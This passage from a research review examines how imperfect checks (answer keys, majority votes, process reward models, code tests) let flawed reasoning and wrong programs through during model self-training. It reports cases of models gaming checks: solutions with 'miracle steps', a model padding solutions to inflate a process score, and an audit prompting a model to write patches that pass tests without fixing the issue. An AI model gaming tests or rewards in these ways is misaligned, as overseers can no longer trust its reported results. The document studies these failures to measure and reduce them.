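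Rejection sampling, by contrast, removes rejected answers and leaves the ratio between the probabilities of accepted answers unchanged. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this for models that retrain only on selected samples. The process converges to the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, provided the starting model gives those outputs some probability. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference also preserves the ratio, since the exact solution weights both answers by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$.

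The table applies these rules to four starting points. The GRPO column treats all rejected answers as one option and shows the probabilities when 99% of samples pass.

| Start: correct / accepted wrong / rejected | $J$ at the start | Rejection sampling: correct / wrong | GRPO: correct / accepted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 1% / 69% | 0.99 | 97% / 3% | 99% / 0.2% |
| 30% / 20% / 50% | 0.71 | 60% / 40% | 82% / 17% |
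| 20% / 30% / 50% | 0.63 | 40% / 60% | 17% / 82% |
| 1% / 30% / 69% | 0.70 | 3% / 97% | 0.2% / 99% |

All four checks have a clearly positive $J$, yet in two cases GRPO ends with lower accuracy than it started with. In the third row, accuracy rises from 20% to about 28% before falling, because the correct answer and the wrong answer that the check accepts both initially take probability from the rejected answers. An early rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a check has no such hole. In the first row, the same kind of hole does almost no harm because the model rarely gave the accepted wrong answer initially.

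The model's initial preference between a correct and a wrong answer decides the outcome only when the check accepts both at the same rate. If the correct answer always passes and the wrong one passes 90% of the time, repeated rejection sampling eventually favours the correct answer. But if the model initially gives the correct answer 1% of the time and the wrong one 30%, the two take about 32 rounds to become equally common. If the wrong answer always passes and the correct one passes only 90% of the time, perhaps because of its format, the wrong answer eventually dominates from any starting point. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of its answer, which stops the more common answer from increasing its lead. If both answers earn the same reward, this would end in an even split, regardless of which is true.

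### One round of filtered synthetic data

Research on synthetic data asks a related question about model collapse, the loss of quality when models train on the output of other models or of their own earlier versions. In an early result, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, showed that an imperfect filter can prevent it. In their theory, a model labels examples from two classes and gets a share $p$ of the labels wrong. A filter keeps correct labels with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and a simple linear classifier trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if

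$$p<\frac{\tau}{\tau+f},$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if $p$ is above that value.

The condition requires correct labels to outnumber wrong ones in the kept set, which is stricter than $J>0$ when the generator is poor. For the filter that keeps 95% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones, the threshold is a generator error rate of 95%. At 98% the classifier fails completely, although $J$ is 0.9 and the repeated loop described earlier would recover. This is because the classifier learns the majority label in a single round, while a model that samples its answers reproduces the mixture of correct and wrong labels and can improve on it in the next round. When the generator is good, the classifier's condition is easier to meet. Without filtering, $J$ is 0 and Rad's model learns nothing, but Feng's classifier still becomes perfect if more than half of the labels are right.

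Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its single most likely answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. At least one of its top 50 candidates was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but picking the candidate the model rated most probable gave only 19.2%, so the model often produced a good answer without ranking it first.

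They then trained new models on the first model's predictions, using a filter that kept every accurate prediction and a set share of the inaccurate ones. Without filtering, even 10 million predictions gave a worse model than the original, which had trained on 200,000 true examples. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. With 10 million examples, the new model matched the original when the filter kept about 54% of inaccurate predictions, a threshold value of about 0.65. The theory would put the threshold at the original model's error rate, about 0.80, which corresponds to keeping 25% of inaccurate predictions. A filter considerably worse than the theory requires was therefore enough to match the original model.

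Outside checks had mixed results in a second experiment, on news summaries written by Llama-2. Selecting the summaries closest to human-written ones worked best. But selection by Llama-3 did about as well as random choice, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, while selection by Llama-2's own confidence produced a model better than the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's confidence picked out examples that were easy to learn, from a larger pool of articles than its original training set. A filter's value depends on how its errors relate to the generator's errors, so an independent or more capable filter is not necessarily a useful one.

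### Many rounds against a biased check

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study what happens when the filtering and retraining continue. Their model is a linear regression, in which the true relation is $y=x^\top\theta^\star$ plus noise and the task is to estimate $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$, which the paper calls its knowledge centre, and accepts a data point if

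$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\|x\|+\sigma_c.$$

The distance $\Delta=\|\theta^\star-\theta_c\|$ is the verifier's bias, and a smaller $r$ makes the verifier more selective. The constant $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Training uses only the accepted points and never uses $\theta_c$ directly.

One round of filtering can help because the initial estimate comes from limited real data and is noisy. The verifier removes points far from its own estimate, which reduces the noise but also pulls the result towards $\theta_c$. The paper's one-round theorem gives a net gain if the bias is small and the verifier accepts enough points.

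Over many rounds, the pull accumulates. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between $\theta_c$ and the model's estimate after $k$ rounds. In $d$ dimensions, with noise variance $\sigma_\xi^2$ and $n_j$ accepted points per dimension in round $j$, the long-run theorem states that for some $\rho<1$

$$D_k\le\rho^{2k}D_0+d\,\sigma_\xi^2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\rho^{2i-1}}{n_{k-i}}.$$

If the number of accepted points grows without limit, the right side goes to zero, so the estimate converges to $\theta_c$, the verifier's estimate. This limit is the true value only if the verifier's estimate is correct. Selectivity affects how fast the estimate converges but not its limit.

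As a one-dimensional example, suppose the true value is 1 and the model's estimate is already correct, so it generates values around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier is centred on 0 and accepts anything between −2 and 2. In the first round it accepts 84% of the values, including most of the good ones, but it rejects more high values than low ones, so the average of the accepted values is 0.72. If the model is retrained each round on unlimited accepted data, this average falls to 0.53 in the second round, 0.40 in the third, and eventually to 0.

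In the limit the squared error is $\Delta^2$, so whether the loop helps depends on the model's initial squared error. A verifier with $\Delta^2=0.1$ improves a model that starts at 0.5 and worsens one that starts at 0.02. Between these cases, a model can improve for several rounds and then get worse, because the noise falls before the bias builds up.

This limit does not contradict Rad's result, because Rad's check errs at random within each class and so favours no particular wrong answer, whereas Yi's verifier biases the estimate in the same direction every round. The closest right-or-wrong counterpart to Yi's verifier is a check that always passes a particular wrong answer. However, a model that never gives that answer cannot learn it from the check, while the regression estimate moves towards $\theta_c$ from any starting point.

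Yi and colleagues also retrained an image generator first trained on 500 real images of handwritten digits. A verifier, a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones, kept the 10% of generated images it rated most realistic for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the strongest verifier had trained on those 60,000 images, so it was passing on information from data the generator had not trained on. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

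## Counts of the errors that pass answer checks and majority votes

How much the theory matters in practice depends on how often real filters accept bad outputs. A check against a correct answer key never accepts a wrong final answer, so researchers auditing these checks look for flawed solutions with correct answers. Researchers auditing majority votes compare the winning answer with the true one and usually ignore the reasoning.

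### Flawed solutions with correct answers

In one training problem, a model must find the fewest weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) shows a model's solution that begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides would not balance even if all the coins were genuine, so the later deductions have no support. The solution still ends with the correct answer, two, so an answer check gives it full reward.

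To estimate how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning, they took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to audit the correct ones. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of them. They told Claude to count skipped steps as flaws, along with guesses, arithmetic slips, logical errors and misused theorems.

The accuracy of such a count depends on the judge. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows one such judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, to be compared with people. Four PhD students marked solutions with correct answers from two trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. In the version rewarded only for its final answers, they found flaws in 152 of 403 such solutions, or 38%. The table pools both versions and shows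 the students' and Gemini's verdicts on the same solutions.

| Problem set | Correct answers | Flawed according to the students | Flawed according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (school competition problems) | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 (30%) |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 (51%) |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 (52%) |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 (58%) |
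| All | 859 | 304 (35%) | 388 (45%) |

Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that the students considered flawed, but the students found no flaw in 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged, about a quarter. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations, but the 98% precision they cite applies to its verdicts of "sound". On MATH-500, Gemini counted more than twice as many flawed solutions as the students did. If Claude overcounted to a similar degree, the true share in Ye's sample would be between 12% and 21%. This is a rough guess, because the two judges had different instructions and marked different solutions.

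The count also depends on the definition of a flaw. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flaws into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x=0$. Another 15 were errors with no effect on the answer, such as getting the sign of a number wrong when the question asks for its absolute value. These two types, more than a third of the flaws, are fairly mild. The 21 "miracle steps" of the paper's title are more serious. In these, the derivation is confused or has already failed, and the correct result then appears without justification.

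Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, use a narrower definition that let human annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. The researchers call the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning the false positive rate, although dividing by the number of correct answers makes it a false discovery rate for reasoning. This share was much higher on hard problem sets than on easy ones, and higher for general models than for mathematics models. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a higher share than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. In one solution, the Llama model listed the steps a derivation would need, carried out none of them, and gave the correct answer, 245.

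Wang and colleagues also generated up to 256 solutions per problem and used a reward model to choose among them. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, but the gap between accuracy measured by final answer and accuracy measured by human marking remained. The gap was larger for pass@N, because one lucky solution among the $N$ samples is enough. One lucky solution is also enough in self-training loops that keep sampling a hard problem until a solution passes.

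### Where the unearned answers come from

Random guessing can't explain many of these cases. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in a thousand attempts. Mang and colleagues therefore tested whether the model could produce the answer without any reasoning. They made it output only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. A random list of 64 numbers would include the answer to an AIME problem about 6% of the time.

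The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of flaws. This fits the idea that the model memorised some answers during pretraining and falls back on them when a derivation fails. Mang and colleagues point out that the link is only a correlation, and finding an answer among 64 candidates does not show that the model would choose it. If the memorisation explanation is right, an answer check is weakest on well-known problems, where a model can match the answer key without solving the problem.

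They also tested stronger models on 32 problems, chosen because the 4-billion-parameter model had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but always through a flawed solution. Human markers found flaws in 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The o4-mini figure may be too high because that model often gave very short explanations. Because the problems were selected this way, the results don't show how often these 2025 models failed on ordinary problems.

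### Correct answers that the check rejects

Answer checks also make the opposite error, rejecting every correct solution to a problem whose answer key is wrong. Mang and colleagues drew 10,000 problems from Polaris, a mathematics training set, and removed those on which Gemini's answer differed from the key. About 9,000 remained, so the answers differed on roughly one problem in ten. Some of these differences must be Gemini's mistakes, so the share of wrong keys is probably below 10%, unless Gemini often makes the same mistake as the key.

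A simple text comparison can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Developers can avoid this by using only problems with whole-number answers. DAPO, an open reinforcement learning recipe based on GRPO, does this for its 17,000 training problems. But short, simple answers are also the easiest to guess or recall, so this choice may reduce false negatives while letting through more flawed solutions with correct answers.

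### Guessing on true-or-false questions

Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues clearly tested Zelikman's warning about guessable tasks in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023). They applied STaR to PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of assumptions. Every answer is true or false. LLaMA 13B, an early open model, had not meaningfully improved after two rounds on 200 puzzles.

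The proposed remedy, LogicGuide, connects the model to a theorem prover. The model first translates the puzzle's assumptions and goal into formal statements. Each time the model is about to draw a conclusion, the prover lists the inferences valid at that point, and the model must choose one before restating it in ordinary language. The model can still stop partway and guess.

Training on all guided solutions with correct answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, but some of these solutions ended in lucky guesses. Training only on solutions whose conclusion the prover had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The benefit carried over to problems solved without the prover. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 52.5% on ReClor, a set of logic questions from real examinations. Training it on 120 of its own correct solutions to simpler puzzles raised its score to 58.3% when it had written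 the solutions without LogicGuide, and to 65% when it had used LogicGuide to write them.

The prover guarantees that each inference follows from the formal assumptions, but not that those assumptions match the puzzle. In tests with three models, 1.6% of guided solutions derived a wrong answer, mostly because the model left out a "not" when translating the puzzle. More often, a bad translation left the model unable to derive anything. The prover thus removed almost all errors of inference, and most of the remaining errors came from translation, which it could not check.

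### Do answer-only rewards still improve reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answer-only rewards improve reasoning even though flawed solutions pass. Suppose a sound solution reaches the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, and a flawed one with probability $\beta$. By their theorem, GRPO makes sound reasoning more common if $\alpha>\beta$. This is the same algebra as Rad's threshold, because an answer check is a noisy check of the reasoning, with $J=\alpha-\beta$.

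The argument has the same weakness, because $\beta$ is an average over all flawed solutions, and some flawed methods reach the correct answer every time. A model that has memorised an answer can produce it after good or bad reasoning, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both close to 1 and the reward hardly distinguishes good reasoning from bad. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail and that training can then reinforce bad reasoning.

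They tested the theorem in their own training run, applying the DAPO recipe to Qwen2.5-32B and using a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning began to rise early in training, as the theorem predicts. By 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time. But on the median one of these questions, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning.

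Further training on these questions would not fix this, because GRPO makes no update from a group in which every answer is correct. Updates become rare well before every solution reaches the correct answer. Suppose half of the solutions to a question are sound and always reach the correct answer. If the flawed solutions reach it 50% of the time, about 90% of groups of eight contain at least one wrong answer and so produce an update. If the flawed solutions reach it 95% of the time, only about 18% of groups do.

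Results on AIME 2024 and 2025 also support the broader claim that reasoning improves. The untrained model eventually catches up with the trained one if each may make many attempts and only the answer counts, but the trained model stays ahead even with 1,024 attempts if the reasoning must also be sound. The difference is less clear on easier problem sets and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. The judge marked each solution three times, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

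In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the original model on solutions from different stages of the training run. Solutions from later stages generally produced better models, even when the judge had found errors in those solutions. A flawed solution can evidently still teach a useful method, so a count of flawed solutions overstates the amount of worthless training data.

Ye's audits support the same conclusion. Claude found flaws in 8% of the GRPO-trained model's correct answers on test problems, compared with 26% in the sample from the untrained model. The trained model solves many more problems, so the two audits cover different sets of answers and the drop is only rough evidence. Overall, the results suggest that answer-only rewards improve reasoning but do not remove flawed methods that reliably reach the correct answer.

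### Filters that read the reasoning

A more direct remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer. PROF, a method from Ye and colleagues, does this with a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a solution.

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the answer key divides them into correct and incorrect.
2. The process reward model scores every step, and each solution gets the average of its step scores.
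3. Among the correct solutions, the filter drops those with the lowest scores. Among the incorrect ones, it drops those with the highest scores or a random selection.
4. GRPO trains on the four that remain, with correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers where possible.

In the audit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Out of every 100 correct solutions, the filter removed about 17 of the 26 flawed ones but also 33 of the 74 sound ones. The flawed share fell from 26% to 18%, whereas dropping half at random would have left it at 26%.

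The gains from training were similarly modest. With PROF, 6% of correct test answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for plain GRPO, and average accuracy on five test sets was 51.7%, compared with 49.9%. PROF generates twice as many solutions per problem, but it still did better when both methods used the same amount of compute.

Adding the process score directly to the reward gave worse results than leaving it out. Accuracy fell to 47.3%, and the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions whose easy steps raised the average score. Using the score as a reward trains the model to write solutions that the process reward model scores too highly, whereas using it as a filter only selects among solutions the model already writes.

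Mang and colleagues instead have Gemini write a ten-point rubric for each problem, which requires, for example, an explicit link between steps. Gemini then scores sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to reproduce those scores. This trained scorer replaces the answer check as the source of the reward. It had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.69 at detecting flawed solutions, compared with 0.38 for a process reward model and 0.55 for an untrained model given only a list of common flaws. Still, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

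After training with rubric rewards, the model found a solution that Gemini accepted as sound for 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems with 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% after answer-only training. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

Gemini generated the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged these results, so part of the gain could reflect Gemini's grading tendencies. The PhD students' labels, which are more independent, show a smaller difference, with flaws in about 33% of correct answers from the rubric-trained model and 38% after answer-only training. The rubric-trained model also had more correct answers in the labelled set (457 against 403), and these may include answers to harder problems where flaws are more common.

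### Why a vote's rewards look better than its labels

A majority vote can pick the wrong answer, and two measures capture this. Label accuracy is the share of problems on which the winning answer is correct. Reward accuracy is the share of samples that receive the reward a perfect answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues reported that for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, label accuracy was only 37% at the start of training, but reward accuracy was 92%.

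The difference arises because most wrong samples get the right reward even when the label is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 15 and the vote chooses 12. A sample that says 20 matches neither, so it gets zero, as it should. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The only misjudged samples are those that say 12, which wrongly earn a reward, and those that say 15, which wrongly earn none. If these make up shares $m$ and $c$ of the samples, averaged over the problems with wrong labels, and label accuracy is $L$, then

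$$\text{reward accuracy}=1-(1-L)(m+c).$$

$m+c$ is about 13% with the reported figures. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that an answer could win the vote with a small share of the samples. In the earlier example of eight samples, where four had the answer 12 and two had 15, six of the eight rewards would be wrong.

A check can have high reward accuracy without identifying any correct answers. The untrained model solved these problems only 12.9% of the time, so a check that rejected every sample would have had a reward accuracy of about 87%. The share of accepted samples that are wrong is more useful, and it can be estimated from Zuo's other figures. The vote accepts the samples that give the most common answer, which made up 16.6% of samples on average. Combining this with the 12.9% of samples that were correct and the 8% that the vote misjudged gives the following breakdown of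 1,000 samples.

| | Accepted by the vote | Rejected by the vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 108 | 21 | 129 |
| Wrong answer | 58 | 813 | 871 |
| Total | 166 | 834 | 1,000 |

About 35% of the accepted samples were therefore wrong, despite the 92% reward accuracy. This estimate is rough because Zuo and colleagues measured the 12.9% with less random sampling than they used in training. If only 10% of the training samples were correct, about 44% of the accepted samples would be wrong.

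Rad's threshold applies to each problem separately, so pooled figures can't show how often the vote meets it. Across all problems, the vote accepts about 83% of correct samples and 7% of wrong ones, which would give a $J$ of about 0.77, comfortably above the threshold. But on the 63% of problems with wrong labels, the vote rejects every correct sample and accepts some wrong ones, so $J$ is zero or negative.

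Reward accuracy also tends to fall as the model's answers become less varied. If every sample gave the winning answer, reward accuracy would equal label accuracy. In Zuo's run on AIME 2024, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy fell but stayed above 75%. The labels can also improve during training. For example, votes among 16 samples from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, became more accurate on AMC problems.

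### Which counts can be compared

Comparisons are safest within a study, where the judge and the definition stay the same. Examples are Ye's 8% and 6% after training, and Mang's 38% and 33%. The 38% from Mang's students and the roughly 30% implied by Wen's run both describe models trained on answer-only rewards, but the judge, the model and the problems differ. Wen's figure is also for the median question, while the others pool all correct answers.

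The answer key's 26% flaw rate counts accepted solutions with flawed reasoning, while the vote's 35% error rate counts only wrong answers, so the small gap does not mean that the answer key is only slightly better. Counting flawed reasoning as an error for the vote too would raise its rate above 35%, because some of the correct answers it accepts also come from flawed reasoning.

| Filter and source | Error counted | Result | Denominator | Judge |
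|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check, untrained model (Ye and colleagues) | Flawed reasoning | 26% | Correct answers among 2,000 samples | Claude |
| Answer check plus process filter (Ye and colleagues) | Flawed reasoning | 18% (calculated) | Correct answers kept by the filter | Claude |
| Answer check, after GRPO (Ye and colleagues) | Flawed reasoning | 8% | Correct answers on test problems | Claude |
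| Answer check plus process filter, after GRPO (Ye and colleagues) | Flawed reasoning | 6% | Correct answers on test problems | Claude |
| Answer check, after answer-only training (Mang and colleagues) | Flawed reasoning | 38% | 403 correct answers | PhD students |
| Answer check, after rubric training (Mang and colleagues) | Flawed reasoning | 33% | 457 correct answers | PhD students |
| Answer check, after DAPO (Wen and colleagues) | Flawed reasoning | About 30% | Correct answers to the median well-learned training question | DeepSeek model |
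| Theorem prover (Poesia and colleagues) | Wrong answer formally derived | 1.6% | Guided solutions | Known answers |
| Majority vote (Zuo and colleagues) | Wrong label | 63% | AIME 2024 problems | Known answers |
| Majority vote (Zuo and colleagues) | Wrong reward | 8% | All samples | Known answers |
| Majority vote (Zuo and colleagues) | Wrong answer accepted | About 35% (estimated) | Accepted samples | Known answers |

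## Counts of the errors that pass human-written and model-written code tests

A code test runs the whole program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it checks more than an answer key, which covers only the last line of a mathematics solution. A test can still accept a program that fails on other inputs, or reject a correct program because an expected output is wrong or reflects a requirement that isn't in the task.

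### What passing a test suite establishes

A specification applies to every input a program might receive, and a test suite tries only some of them. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval, an early set of 164 Python problems. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. In shortened form, ChatGPT's function was:

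```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

| Inputs | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The function sorts the shared elements, then turns them back into a set, which has no guaranteed order. In a set this small, Python happens to list the integers from 0 to 7 in increasing order but puts 8 first. The mistake therefore shows only in the fourth test, which Liu and colleagues added.

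If a fault affects a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, $n$ random tests all miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a fault that affects 1% of inputs, ten tests all miss it about 90% of the time, and 500 tests all miss it less than 1% of the time. But some faults almost never show on random inputs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that asks for the total length of the paths from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which are shallow. It runs out of time only on a tree built to be deep, such as one long chain.

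A test suite also gives the same wrong program the same result every time, so its errors are systematic and do not average out during training as random errors can. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this point with a training experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

### Early counts

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes an early system for programming contests, counted the errors that passed the tests in three datasets. For each dataset, the researchers chose 50 problems that the system had apparently solved and examined one accepted program per problem by hand.

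| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

These are false discovery rates, and heavy sampling raised them, as it did in Rao's estimate for mathematics. The model had a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and 200 at each HumanEval problem.

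The researchers reduced the CodeContests rate by altering test inputs to make new ones and by dropping problems with too few tests. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 13%. That figure is for the validation problems, and the researchers did not drop weakly tested problems from the much larger training set.

The added tests also caused false negatives. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked all 1.18 million of them and found that about a third were invalid because they broke the rules of their own problem, for example by supplying a graph with a cycle when the task promises a graph without one. They then ran up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions on each of 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The two main causes were invalid inputs and problems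 with several right answers, for which the dataset could accept only one. A suite that rejects nearly everything has few false positives, so the low false positive rate made these tests look better than they were.

Liu and colleagues used EvalPlus to build a larger test suite for HumanEval. ChatGPT wrote about 30 new inputs per task, a program altered these slightly to produce about a thousand more, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 14% of the programs that the original tests had accepted were wrong. AlphaCode's figure of 30% for the same dataset came from a weaker model with 200 attempts per problem, while GPT-4 had one.

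Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of the 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejects 31 December 1999. None of the original tests had exposed that fault.

### Tests from real software projects

Many newer training tasks come from real software projects. The model is given a description of a reported problem, called an issue, and edits the project's code to fix it. This edit is called a patch, and the developers' own fix is the reference patch. People who build such tasks usually require the tests to fail before the reference patch is applied and pass afterward. The Qwen Team (2026) points out in *The Verification Horizon* that this does not guarantee that the tests match the written task, because what the developers wanted may depend on project conventions or on discussions that the issue leaves out.

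*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks accept a wrong patch when a language model deliberately tries to write one. The main sample was 49 tasks from two projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues that human developers had screened. The model wrote up to three patches per task, with instructions to pass the tests without solving the issue. A passing patch counted as wrong only if it behaved differently from the reference patch on the same inputs.

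The first version of the audit, from June 2026, did not compare passing patches with the developers' fix. It reported that the tests for 14 tasks (28.6%) accepted a wrong patch, but on three of those tasks every passing patch was the developers' fix. The current version gives 11 tasks (22.4%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 36%. A stronger model found wrong patches that passed the tests on many more tasks.

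| Model that wrote the patches | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently | Tasks where the difference appears on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

In the runs in the last row, 31% of the passing patches matched the reference patch, so the audit would have counted many correct fixes as wrong without this comparison. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. Reviewers in an earlier study examined patches that behaved differently from the reference and could confirm only 28.6% as incorrect.

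These percentages measure how many tasks have tests that can miss an error, not how often a model makes such an error. To measure the latter, Rajan examined patches that other developers had already used as training data because they passed the tests. Among 873 patches that differed from the reference, 19.4% gave a different result on a case the issue describes, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Two reviewing models agreed that 6.4% were wrong, and at least one of them flagged 10.5%. The corresponding rates in two other public training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled any of these cases.

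*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate for benchmark results. One model agent looked for requirements that a passing patch might violate and wrote tests for them, and a second agent removed tests that required more than the task did. Of 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one of the remaining tests. Counting those attempts as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

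On the DeepSWE benchmark, which both audits covered, TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts, while Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) as wrong. The models and attempts differed, but the standard of proof probably explains more of the gap. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two screening models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12 and left 15 unresolved. The two audits found discrepancies in similar shares of the code but disagreed about how many were errors. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound.

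### When one model writes the code and the tests

Most programming tasks come without good tests, so some methods have a model write them. A test needs an input and an expected output. Running a program on the input is an external step, because the result does not depend on the model's prediction of it. Choosing the expected output is external only if something other than the model, such as a reference program, supplies it. If the model derives it from the task description, the test contains the model's own judgement.

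CodeT (Chen et al., 2023) has one model write many programs and many tests for a task, then runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass the same tests, multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and picks a program from the group with the highest product. Because the model supplies the expected outputs, this resembles a majority vote.

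CURE, a 2025 reinforcement learning method, trains a model to write both programs and tests. Tests supplied with the training problems determine which programs count as correct. A test written by the model earns a reward if the programs counted as correct pass it and the others fail. The supplied tests are an external check, but their errors affect the rewards for both programs and tests.

In Absolute Zero, also from 2025, the model invents small programs and inputs, and Python computes the outputs. In one type of exercise, the model must predict the output. The expected output cannot be wrong, because the program itself defines the task. For the same reason, the check covers only how code runs, not whether a program does what a person asked for.

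When the model does interpret a request, the same misunderstanding can affect both the program and the test. For example, if the task is to remove every number that occurs more than once in a list, the correct output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] is [1, 3, 4]. A model that interprets the task as keeping one copy of each number writes a program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4] and a test that expects the same output. The wrong program passes this test and a correct program fails it, so for these two programs $f=1$, $\tau=0$ and $J=-1$. In CodeT, if 60 of 100 programs and 6 of 10 tests share the misunderstanding, the wrong group scores 60 × 6 = 360 and the correct group scores 40 × 4 = 160.

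Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes. They collected faulty programs from five models on three sets of Python problems and excluded those that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they kept the fault that was hardest to detect. The models then wrote tests, and a test counted as detecting a fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference program passed it.

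Tests that the model wrote in a fresh session, from the task description alone, detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the faulty program was already in the conversation. In related comparisons where the model saw the code, asking it to reason step by step or to verify its tests did not eliminate the difference, even though it often wrote more tests.

The tests ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average in both conditions, so coverage does not explain the difference. Tests written from the task alone often triggered fewer faults than tests written with the code in view, but caught more of them. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the expected outputs in the tests written from the task alone were probably better, although they did not measure this directly.

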